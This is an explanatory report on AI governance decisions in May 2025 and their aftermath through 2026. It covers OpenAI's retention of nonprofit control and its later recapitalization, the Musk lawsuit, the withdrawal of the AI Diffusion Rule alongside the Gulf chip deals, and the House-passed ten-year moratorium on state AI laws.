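# AI governance in May 2025: OpenAI's nonprofit reversal, chip deals and a state-law moratorium

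## The month in outline, and OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control

In May 2025 several companies and government bodies made decisions, mostly independently, about who controls advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. President Joe Biden had relied on an October 2023 executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and soon ordered officials to draft a policy aimed at American dominance in AI. Older laws on fraud, discrimination and product liability still applied to AI products, and export controls still limited sales of advanced chips. But no federal law specified how companies had to test powerful new models or when they had to hold them back.

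State legislators were meanwhile passing their own AI laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies had also promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not reduce to an acceptable level. These commitments were largely voluntary, and each company wrote its own framework and could rewrite it. Who can dismiss a company's directors matters a good deal when the law leaves such decisions to the company.

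The main events of the month were these:

- **5 May:** OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its nonprofit would keep control of its business.
- **8 May:** An international group of scientists published the Singapore Consensus, a shared set of research priorities for AI safety.
- **11 May:** Republicans in the House of Representatives released the text of a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws.
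- **12–13 May:** The Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for exports of AI chips.
- **13–16 May:** Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where large chip deals followed.
- **22 May:** The House passed the bill containing the moratorium. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a data-center project in Abu Dhabi.

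### The capped-profit company and the plan to replace it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power and staff they needed, so in 2019 they set up a for-profit subsidiary with an unusual cap on investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, later investors had lower caps, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit. If AGI made OpenAI extremely profitable, most of the money would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board, whose directors had a duty to the mission, also governed the subsidiary.

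In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end both parts of that arrangement. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and no cap, and it would run the business. The nonprofit would hold some of the shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work. Shibu (2025), in *‘Our Mission Remains the Same’*, wrote that the plan would let the for-profit business eventually control its own operations. The Delaware Department of Justice was more direct in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), stating that OpenAI had proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit's activities.

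Delaware introduced the PBC form in 2013, and other states copied it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business*. A company that adopts it must name a public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects. The form does not fix how much weight each gets. Enforcement is also weak, because under Delaware's statute only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and generally only if together they hold at least 2 percent of the shares. Neither the people the company harms nor the public it exists to benefit has that right.

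### Objections, and the attorneys general

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, had already sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, of turning a charity into a source of private profit. *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter signed in April 2025 by several former employees and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, focused instead on keeping the nonprofit in control. It argued that a board with a legal duty to humanity could refuse to release a dangerous system, and that no payment to the charity would make up for losing that power. A coalition of California nonprofits and foundations was more concerned with money. It argued that the public had a claim on what OpenAI had built because it had grown up as a tax-exempt charity, and that the state should ensure the charity received full value.

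The letter and the coalition both appealed to attorneys general because a charity has no owners who can sue if its directors sell its assets too cheaply, as a company's shareholders can. A charity's intended beneficiaries are usually too scattered to act and have no standing in court, so the law has a state official act for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California's claim to oversight comes from a state law on charitable trusts, under which its attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere, and protects those assets (California Attorney General, 2025).

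Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, hired the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. OpenAI credited its change of plan to civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two offices. Jennings's office described its role as "prompting" the change, which is probably more accurate, because neither official had agreed to the December plan and either could have asked a court to block the restructuring. Even a slow lawsuit would have hurt a company trying to raise tens of billions of dollars.

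### What OpenAI kept and what it dropped

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) published *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, a short statement from its board followed by a letter from Altman to employees. The board made four points:

1. The nonprofit would continue to oversee and control OpenAI.
2. The for-profit subsidiary would become a PBC.
3. The nonprofit would control the PBC and also be a large shareholder in it.
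4. The PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit.

OpenAI reversed the part of its December plan that concerned control. It kept the planned conversion to a PBC and the planned end of the capped-profit structure. The four points do not mention the cap, but Altman describes the change further down, in his letter, as a move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

A simplified case shows how much money can depend on whether investors' returns are capped. If investors put in $1 billion under a cap of 100 times their money, and the company eventually pays out $400 billion, the investors take the first $100 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $300 billion. If there is no cap and the nonprofit instead holds 26 percent of ordinary shares, the figure OpenAI later arrived at, it gets $104 billion. The other $196 billion it would have received under the cap goes to the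 other shareholders.

The exchange favors the nonprofit when payouts are smaller. If the company pays out only $80 billion, capped investors take all of it, while a 26 percent shareholder collects $20.8 billion. The two arrangements are worth the same to the nonprofit at a payout of about $135 billion, where the amount above $100 billion equals 26 percent of the total. OpenAI's real caps varied from investor to investor, so the true break-even point was different. Dropping the cap thus gave the nonprofit a surer income but removed most of its claim on an enormous success, the case the founders had designed the cap for.

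Altman said the cap on investors' returns made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not now that there are many developers. That is not a very convincing reason for the charity to give up the cap, because if competition keeps returns moderate, the cap costs investors little. The need for capital explains the decision better. Altman put it at hundreds of billions of dollars and possibly trillions, and investors on that scale prefer ordinary shares. They seem to have cared less about who appointed the board. Two days after the announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported that, according to Altman, the Japanese investment group SoftBank stood by its commitment of up to $30 billion.

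Press accounts differed on how much of the company the nonprofit would own, and some reported that Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, had promised it a majority. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* said it would become the largest shareholder. OpenAI's own text promised the nonprofit power over the board, but neither a majority nor the largest stake. The board wrote "a large shareholder" and Altman wrote "a big shareholder", in an amount that independent financial advisers would support, and neither gave a percentage. In September, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, valued the stake at more than $100 billion but still gave no percentage. When the deal closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit held 26 percent, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27 percent.

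### How much the control is worth

Critics doubted that this power would have much effect. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because, he said, the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the for-profit. OpenAI had also told reporters in May that the same people would probably sit on both boards at first, which would mean they were overseeing themselves.

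OpenAI answered that little had changed, and Taylor described the May plan as "extremely close" to the existing structure. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the old structure worked, but it had already been tested when the nonprofit's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. Weissman therefore overstated the point slightly, since the nonprofit had once used its strongest power, although it could not uphold the decision.

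The terms of October 2025 are the better guide to what the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can do. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. Employees, former employees and other investors held 47 percent, and Microsoft held the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant restores some of the upside the nonprofit lost when OpenAI dropped its profit cap, but how much is hard to judge because OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant".

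The Foundation's power over directors comes from Class N stock, which only it holds, and does not depend on any of these percentages. Under the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General, as long as the Foundation holds that stock, its board can remove the company's directors and has the sole power to appoint them, so holders of the other 74 percent cannot appoint any. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or its material assets, or, with an exception for an existing class of stock, to create new shares that vote on directors.

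The drafting leaves ways for the Foundation to lose or give up some control. The word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them, so other shareholders may have some way to vote a director out. The Foundation's board may also decide to give up its Class N shares. Before it agrees to a change of control or to losing its appointment right, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice. This doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but three weeks is enough time to go to court, and the attorney general may hire experts to examine the deal at the Foundation's expense.

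After the recapitalization, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, an overlap OpenAI defended as a way to avoid fragmented governance. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Both attorneys general wanted the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who is not on the company's board. California also required annual training to remind directors who sit on both boards that their duty is to the mission. The company's compliance chief and outside lawyers deliver the training.

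The terms are stricter on safety than the PBC form requires. An ordinary PBC board weighs its public benefit against profit, but when OpenAI's board decides a safety or security issue, it must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The obvious weakness is that the rule depends on how directors classify a decision. Whether to release a model in March or June is both a commercial and a safety question, and the rule helps only if the directors treat it as a safety question.

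The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract with the company gives it what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can order changes, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This is the most concrete power in the settlement, but it is difficult for outsiders to check. The company must report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general each quarter, but the commitments do not require the committee's decisions to be published.

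On paper, the nonprofit ended 2025 with more defined powers than it would have had under the December 2024 plan, but a smaller claim on extreme profits than it had in 2019. Weissman's objection still applies in a narrower form, because nearly all the people who hold those powers also run the company those powers are meant to restrain.

### Musk's lawsuit

The 5 May decision did not satisfy Musk, who continued the case. That October, OpenAI (2025) asked the court for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on several claims, including breach of charitable trust. That claim still went before a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

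Musk's lawyers argued that the founders had hollowed out the nonprofit after 2019 by moving its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit. One of them, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had backed the creation of a for-profit arm, had wanted to control it, and sued only after founding a rival, xAI. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they also argued the $38 million had come without conditions, so there was no trust for Musk to enforce. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit dismantled, and OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit.

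On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, because he had known of the conduct in question more than three years before filing. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Molo correctly stressed to the Daily Journal that there had been no finding on breach of charitable trust, which means no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Any appeal would have to overcome the finding that he sued too late before it could reach the charitable trust claim.

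### The structure in late 2026

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on model testing for the US government. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment met Delaware's requirement for a second separate director, about a month before the deadline. California requires a "current" director, as of October 2025, to serve on the Foundation's board alone, and on a literal reading a newcomer does not count. When it appointed Christiano, the Foundation did not announce that any such director would serve on its board alone.

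Release decisions still start inside the company, according to Stokel-Walker. An internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, the chief executive, or someone standing in for him decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The release goes ahead unless the Foundation's committee steps in to stop it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. Aprill also thought directors who sit on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and pointed out that companies have to disclose little about how they govern themselves.

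The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, while the trust that protects Anthropic's mission appoints four of that company's seven. However, Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they do not also serve as its directors.

The Foundation is now very rich on paper. According to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), at the end of 2025 it held equity valued at $140.2 billion and rights to further shares valued at $26.8 billion. It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of those assets. Most of the wealth arrived only in late October, and the Foundation has since hired staff and set out more of its funding plans, so the ratio for 2026 will be more informative.

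OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion by May 2026, is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, though Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that it had not set a date. A listing would bring in many more shareholders with an interest in returns. Under the October 2025 terms, the Foundation would still choose the directors for as long as its own board wants to keep the Class N shares.

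## The end of the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf chip deals

A week after OpenAI changed its plans, the US government dropped its main rule on which countries companies could build large AI data centers in. Advanced AI runs on specialized chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, can therefore influence who develops advanced AI by deciding who may buy the chips. It does this mainly through export licenses, which are permissions to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer, often with conditions.

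BIS began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office, would have extended the requirement worldwide.

### How the rule would have worked

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a license to send advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country. Companies based in 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy without a license if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. BIS would normally refuse applications for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Every other country fell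 into a middle tier, which included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states.

BIS set quotas for the middle tier in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally grant licenses up to that total and refuse them beyond it, though it could double the quota for a government that promised to protect the chips. A single buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

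Data-center operators that passed a security review could go well beyond the country quota:

- An operator based in the United States or an allied country could get one approval for data centers almost anywhere. It could place at most 25 percent of its total computing power outside that group of countries, and at most 7 percent in any single country there. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power at home.
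- An operator from a middle-tier country could apply for approval one country at a time. Its ceiling in each country rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep such operators about 12 months behind the size of cluster it expected the most advanced models to need.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a single theft can't be undone. BIS required a license to export the weights of closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. American and allied companies could still store such weights in most countries if they met security conditions, and BIS put no new limits on using the models over the internet. It exempted open models and any closed model less capable than the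 best open one, so the control would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

### What BIS did in May

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Chipmakers and governments in the middle tier objected to the rule. Two days before the deadline, Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who ran BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BIS promised a replacement but gave no date.

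The announcement did not repeal the rule, because a published regulation remains law until the agency publishes another one removing it. The wording was unclear on this point. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, notes that a version dated 12 May said Commerce had "initiated" a rescission, while the web page of 13 May said it had "announced" one. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) wrongly told the law firm's clients that BIS had "formally rescinded" the rule.

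The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published three guidance documents on the same day. The most far-reaching, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), covers the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei. It applies an existing ban on dealing in any item if you know that someone broke US export law in making or moving it. Huawei probably designed the chips with American software, or had them made on equipment that depends on American technology, so someone probably needed a US license to produce them. Without that license, BIS argued, anyone who uses the chips risks violating US law, even a foreign company outside the United States. The only activity BIS promised not to penalize was buying a chip to test it.

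Commerce's first press statement was blunter than the guidance, saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The Japan Times reported that the department soon changed this to a warning about "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips. The legal position in the guidance did not change, but the new wording made it sound less like a worldwide ban. The change did not satisfy China, which had agreed to a tariff truce with the United States in Geneva earlier that month. According to Fortune (2025), Beijing accused Washington of undermining the Geneva consensus and then threatened legal consequences for anyone who helped carry out the US measures.

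A second document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), dealt with companies that rent out computing power. It warned that a seller might need a license if it knew that a data center would use its chips to train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover a Chinese company renting American chips in Malaysia to train a commercial chatbot.

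The third document was a checklist for preventing diversion, the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden buyers. Crowell & Moring reproduced the warning signs, which include a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022 and a data center whose operator cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling to run what was ordered. BIS also advised sellers to examine data centers above 10 megawatts more closely and recommended site visits.

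### What the Gulf deals promised

Trump was in Riyadh when BIS made its announcement, and American companies used his Gulf tour to announce very large projects. Their Saudi partner was Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Their partner in the UAE was G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

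Nvidia (2025) announced its partnership with Humain on 13 May, and AMD, its main American rival, announced a $10 billion venture with the same company. The UAE projects were even bigger, but only press reports gave a figure for the number of chips involved. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers there.

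| Project | Size | Status in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Humain | 18,000 GB300 chips first; up to 500 megawatts over five years | Companies had announced it |
| AMD and Humain | $10 billion; up to 500 megawatts over five years | Companies had announced it |
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts | Governments had announced it |
| Stargate UAE, part of the campus, with OpenAI and Oracle as operators | 1 gigawatt, the first 200 megawatts in 2026 | Companies had announced it |
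| Chip imports to the UAE | 500,000 a year, about 100,000 of them for G42 | Press reports only |

None of the announcements included an export license, and the October 2023 rules still required one for both countries.

The reported UAE agreement would have far exceeded the Diffusion Rule's limits. Nvidia's B200, a leading chip at the time, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 100,000 of them a year for G42 would come to 3.6 billion TPP. The quota for the whole UAE would have been 790 million TPP over three years. G42 alone would have received more than four and a half times that in one year. Even if BIS had doubled the quota, G42's chips that year would have come to more than twice the new limit.

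The comparison slightly overstates how restrictive the rule was, because G42 could have applied for approval as a trusted operator. Even with approval, G42's ceiling would have been lower than one year's deliveries under the reported agreement until the last quarter of 2026. By the end of 2027 it could have had about 140,000 B200s in the UAE, fewer than the agreement would have given it in two years.

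The other 400,000 chips a year would not have counted against the UAE's quota if the American companies buying them had passed the security review. But each company could have placed at most 7 percent of its computing power in the UAE. To install 400,000 B200s there, the companies would have needed computing power equivalent to about 5.7 million B200s worldwide.

### Arguments over the deals

Supporters of the deals argued that the Gulf would build large data centers in any case and that the United States should want them to run on American chips. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, warned that refusing to sell would push the region toward Huawei. The Gulf states also had money and energy to spare, while American developers were struggling to get enough electricity at home. BIS had accepted part of this argument in the Diffusion Rule, writing in January 2025 that American developers might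 need large clusters abroad for the country to keep its lead.

In 2025, the warning about Huawei was weaker than it sounded. Kessler told Congress in June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China, so it could not have supplied anything close to what the UAE reportedly wanted. BIS had also just publicly warned that using those chips was legally risky. The argument is stronger over the long term, because a country that builds its data centers and software around one supplier's chips tends to stay with that supplier.

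Critics' first worry was that chips would be diverted to China. G42 had worked with Huawei before cutting back its Chinese ties to win American partners, including Microsoft. Sacks replied that modern AI servers come in racks weighing about two tons, so an inspector can visit a data center and count them. Such inspections are a good safeguard against large-scale smuggling, but not against remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power over the internet and the chips never leave the data center. The policy statement of 13 May only partly addressed remote access.

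Some also worried that computing power would move offshore. The Diffusion Rule's percentage limits were meant to keep most of it in the United States and allied countries, and the Gulf deals had no publicly known equivalent. The White House answered that the UAE had promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Even if the UAE kept that promise, the American share of the total would still fall, though more slowly.

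The last objection concerned the Trump family's business interests. Earlier in May, World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, said that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, would use World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a firm backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. The White House and the company denied any connection with chip policy. The timing makes it hard for the administration to show that it judged the sales on security grounds alone, though it doesn't prove an exchange of favors.

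### How the Gulf projects progressed

Chips reached the Gulf much more slowly than the announcements suggested, because BIS still had to license them. Microsoft received licenses in September 2025 for its own data centers in the UAE. In November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain, provided the companies met security and reporting requirements. It said that "both companies" could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, which most naturally means 35,000 each but could mean a shared total.

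Even at 35,000 chips, G42's allocation was about a third of the annual number Reuters had reported. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips draw about 70 megawatts, around a third of the 200 megawatts the Stargate UAE partners had promised for 2026. Opening the full first phase therefore required further licenses, for G42 or for the American companies involved.

Humain's plans kept growing faster than its export approvals. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reported a new plan to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, including some in US data centers, where Humain would need no export license. In July 2026 BIS issued a regulation easing the rules on chip exports to the UAE.

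By then the war with Iran had exposed Gulf data centers to attack, a risk that the debate of 2025 had hardly touched. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. A 5-gigawatt campus on a single site is an obvious target, and its backers reportedly planned to spread it over several locations. That would limit the damage from any one strike, but it would also make it harder to use all the chips for one training run and give inspectors more buildings to visit.

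### From the non-enforcement order to the November 2026 rule

The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule took much longer than the deals. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several forms it might take, from a stricter worldwide system without tiers to controls aimed at smuggling centers in Southeast Asia. The government's regulatory agenda described the replacement as a "more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

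Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the GAO in November 2025 whether the order not to enforce the old rule was itself a rule, as Pillsbury recounts. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send Congress each new rule before it takes effect, and gives Congress a period in which to vote it down by a special procedure. Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it meant to use its enforcement staff. GAO disagreed in its decision of 12 May 2026. It found that Commerce had changed companies' obligations by suspending the Diffusion Rule for everyone it applied to, with no further step to come. GAO concluded that the order was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

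GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, although most people had stopped thinking about it a year earlier. GAO could not force Commerce to act, but companies that had shipped chips without the licenses the rule required were relying on a promise in a press release, and prosecutors normally have five years to bring an export case. The same month, according to Miller & Chevalier, BIS reminded exporters that the license requirements from before the Diffusion Rule also still applied.

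The Diffusion Rule formally ended on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule, in force that day, removed most of it, including the quotas' license exceptions and the control on model weights. The new rule kept worldwide US jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and an exception for chip manufacturing. Companies were again mainly responsible for protecting their own closed models from theft.

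The new rule went furthest on remote access, which BIS had only partly covered in May 2025. Exporting chips to any destination now requires a license if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS no longer has to show a link to weapons or military intelligence. The threshold is low, at about 330 B200s, and an operator cannot stay below it by splitting a customer's work among linked sites, because BIS adds together data centers that work as one system.

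BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considered the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The background included the case of Megaspeed, a company that had reportedly arranged $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia and may have sent some of the chips to China. The new requirements resemble the targeted option on Jenner & Block's list more than the worldwide system of January 2025.

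The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that they had never seen this happen before. BIS must still enforce the rule, and data centers that already provided that much computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

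## The House vote for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

House Republicans published their plan to suspend state AI laws on 11 May 2025, two days before the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule. The plan was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Unlike most preemption by Congress, it did not replace the state rules with federal ones.

The moratorium took up a few pages of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a bill of more than a thousand pages that mostly concerned taxes, Medicaid and immigration. Republicans were using budget reconciliation to pass it, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and the Republicans had 53.

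### What section 43201(c) banned

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* gave the Commerce Department $500 million, available until September 2034, to replace old computer systems with commercial AI and to improve cybersecurity. Subsection (c) barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could still pass such laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* described this as unlikely.

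The moratorium defined its terms broadly. An AI model was a software component that uses AI to produce outputs from inputs, and an AI system was any hardware, tool or data system that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistics or "data analytics" that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision, which would include an ordinary credit score. This last definition closely follows the wording of a 2021 New York City law on hiring software, which the moratorium would have suspended.

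There were two exceptions. The first was for laws that met all of these conditions:

1. The law's main purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up its adoption, for instance by simplifying permits.
2. It puts no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design, documentation or liability rule, unless the requirement comes from federal law or from a general law that treats comparable non-AI systems the same way.
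3. Any fee or bond is reasonable, reflects costs and is the same for comparable systems.

The second exception was for any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

Read literally, the first exception protects very few general laws. A state civil rights act that treats hiring software and a paper test alike meets the second condition but fails the first, because legislators did not pass it to help AI spread. It would survive only if a court decided that it did not "regulate" AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, the think tank that proposed a moratorium in 2024, assumed that general laws would survive. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes him as saying that civil rights, product defect and consumer protection laws would all still apply. Most judges would probably have agreed, but the text gave companies grounds to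 argue otherwise.

Laws written specifically for AI had much less chance of escaping the moratorium. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, was the broadest in the country and covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists its main duties, including risk management programs, impact assessments and "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The moratorium would have frozen all of these. The act was meant to protect consumers, required documentation, applied only to AI and carried civil penalties.

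California's AB 2013, also from 2024, was much less demanding. It required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, starting in January 2026. The moratorium would still have blocked it, because the first exception does not cover laws that impose documentation requirements.

Another California law from 2024, AB 1831, extended the state's child pornography crimes to AI-generated images. The second exception, which was not in the 11 May text, would have let prosecutors keep enforcing it.

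### How it passed the House

The House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the text on 13 May. Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, moved to delete the moratorium, calling it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech", according to Privacy Daily (2025). The committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) records that his motion failed 24–29 and that the committee then approved the communications part of the bill, which contained the moratorium, 29–24. The Markup (2025) gave the result as 30–24, but that was the vote on the health part.

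On 16 May the House Budget Committee voted down the whole bill because several Republicans wanted deeper spending cuts, but it approved the bill two days later. Before the bill reached the floor, Republicans added the exception for criminal penalties and the phrase about interstate commerce. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to strike the moratorium in the Rules Committee. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214.

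Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill. On 3 June she wrote on X that she had not known about the AI section and would have voted no if she had. The bill passed by one vote, so her opposition would have defeated it that day. Her admission is a good reason not to treat the House vote as a judgment on state AI laws. Most Republicans were voting for tax cuts, and most Democrats would have opposed the bill even without the moratorium.

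### Arguments for and against

Supporters mainly complained that companies would have to follow a patchwork of state laws. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reported about 1,000 state and local AI bills, enacted or pending. That number exaggerates the burden, since most bills never pass. Still, a small company that sells nationwide can struggle with even a handful of laws if each defines a risky system differently.

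They also argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American developers in their competition with China. This was harder to support in 2025, because no state limited how powerful a model a company could train, and China had its own binding rules, including security reviews for public chatbots.

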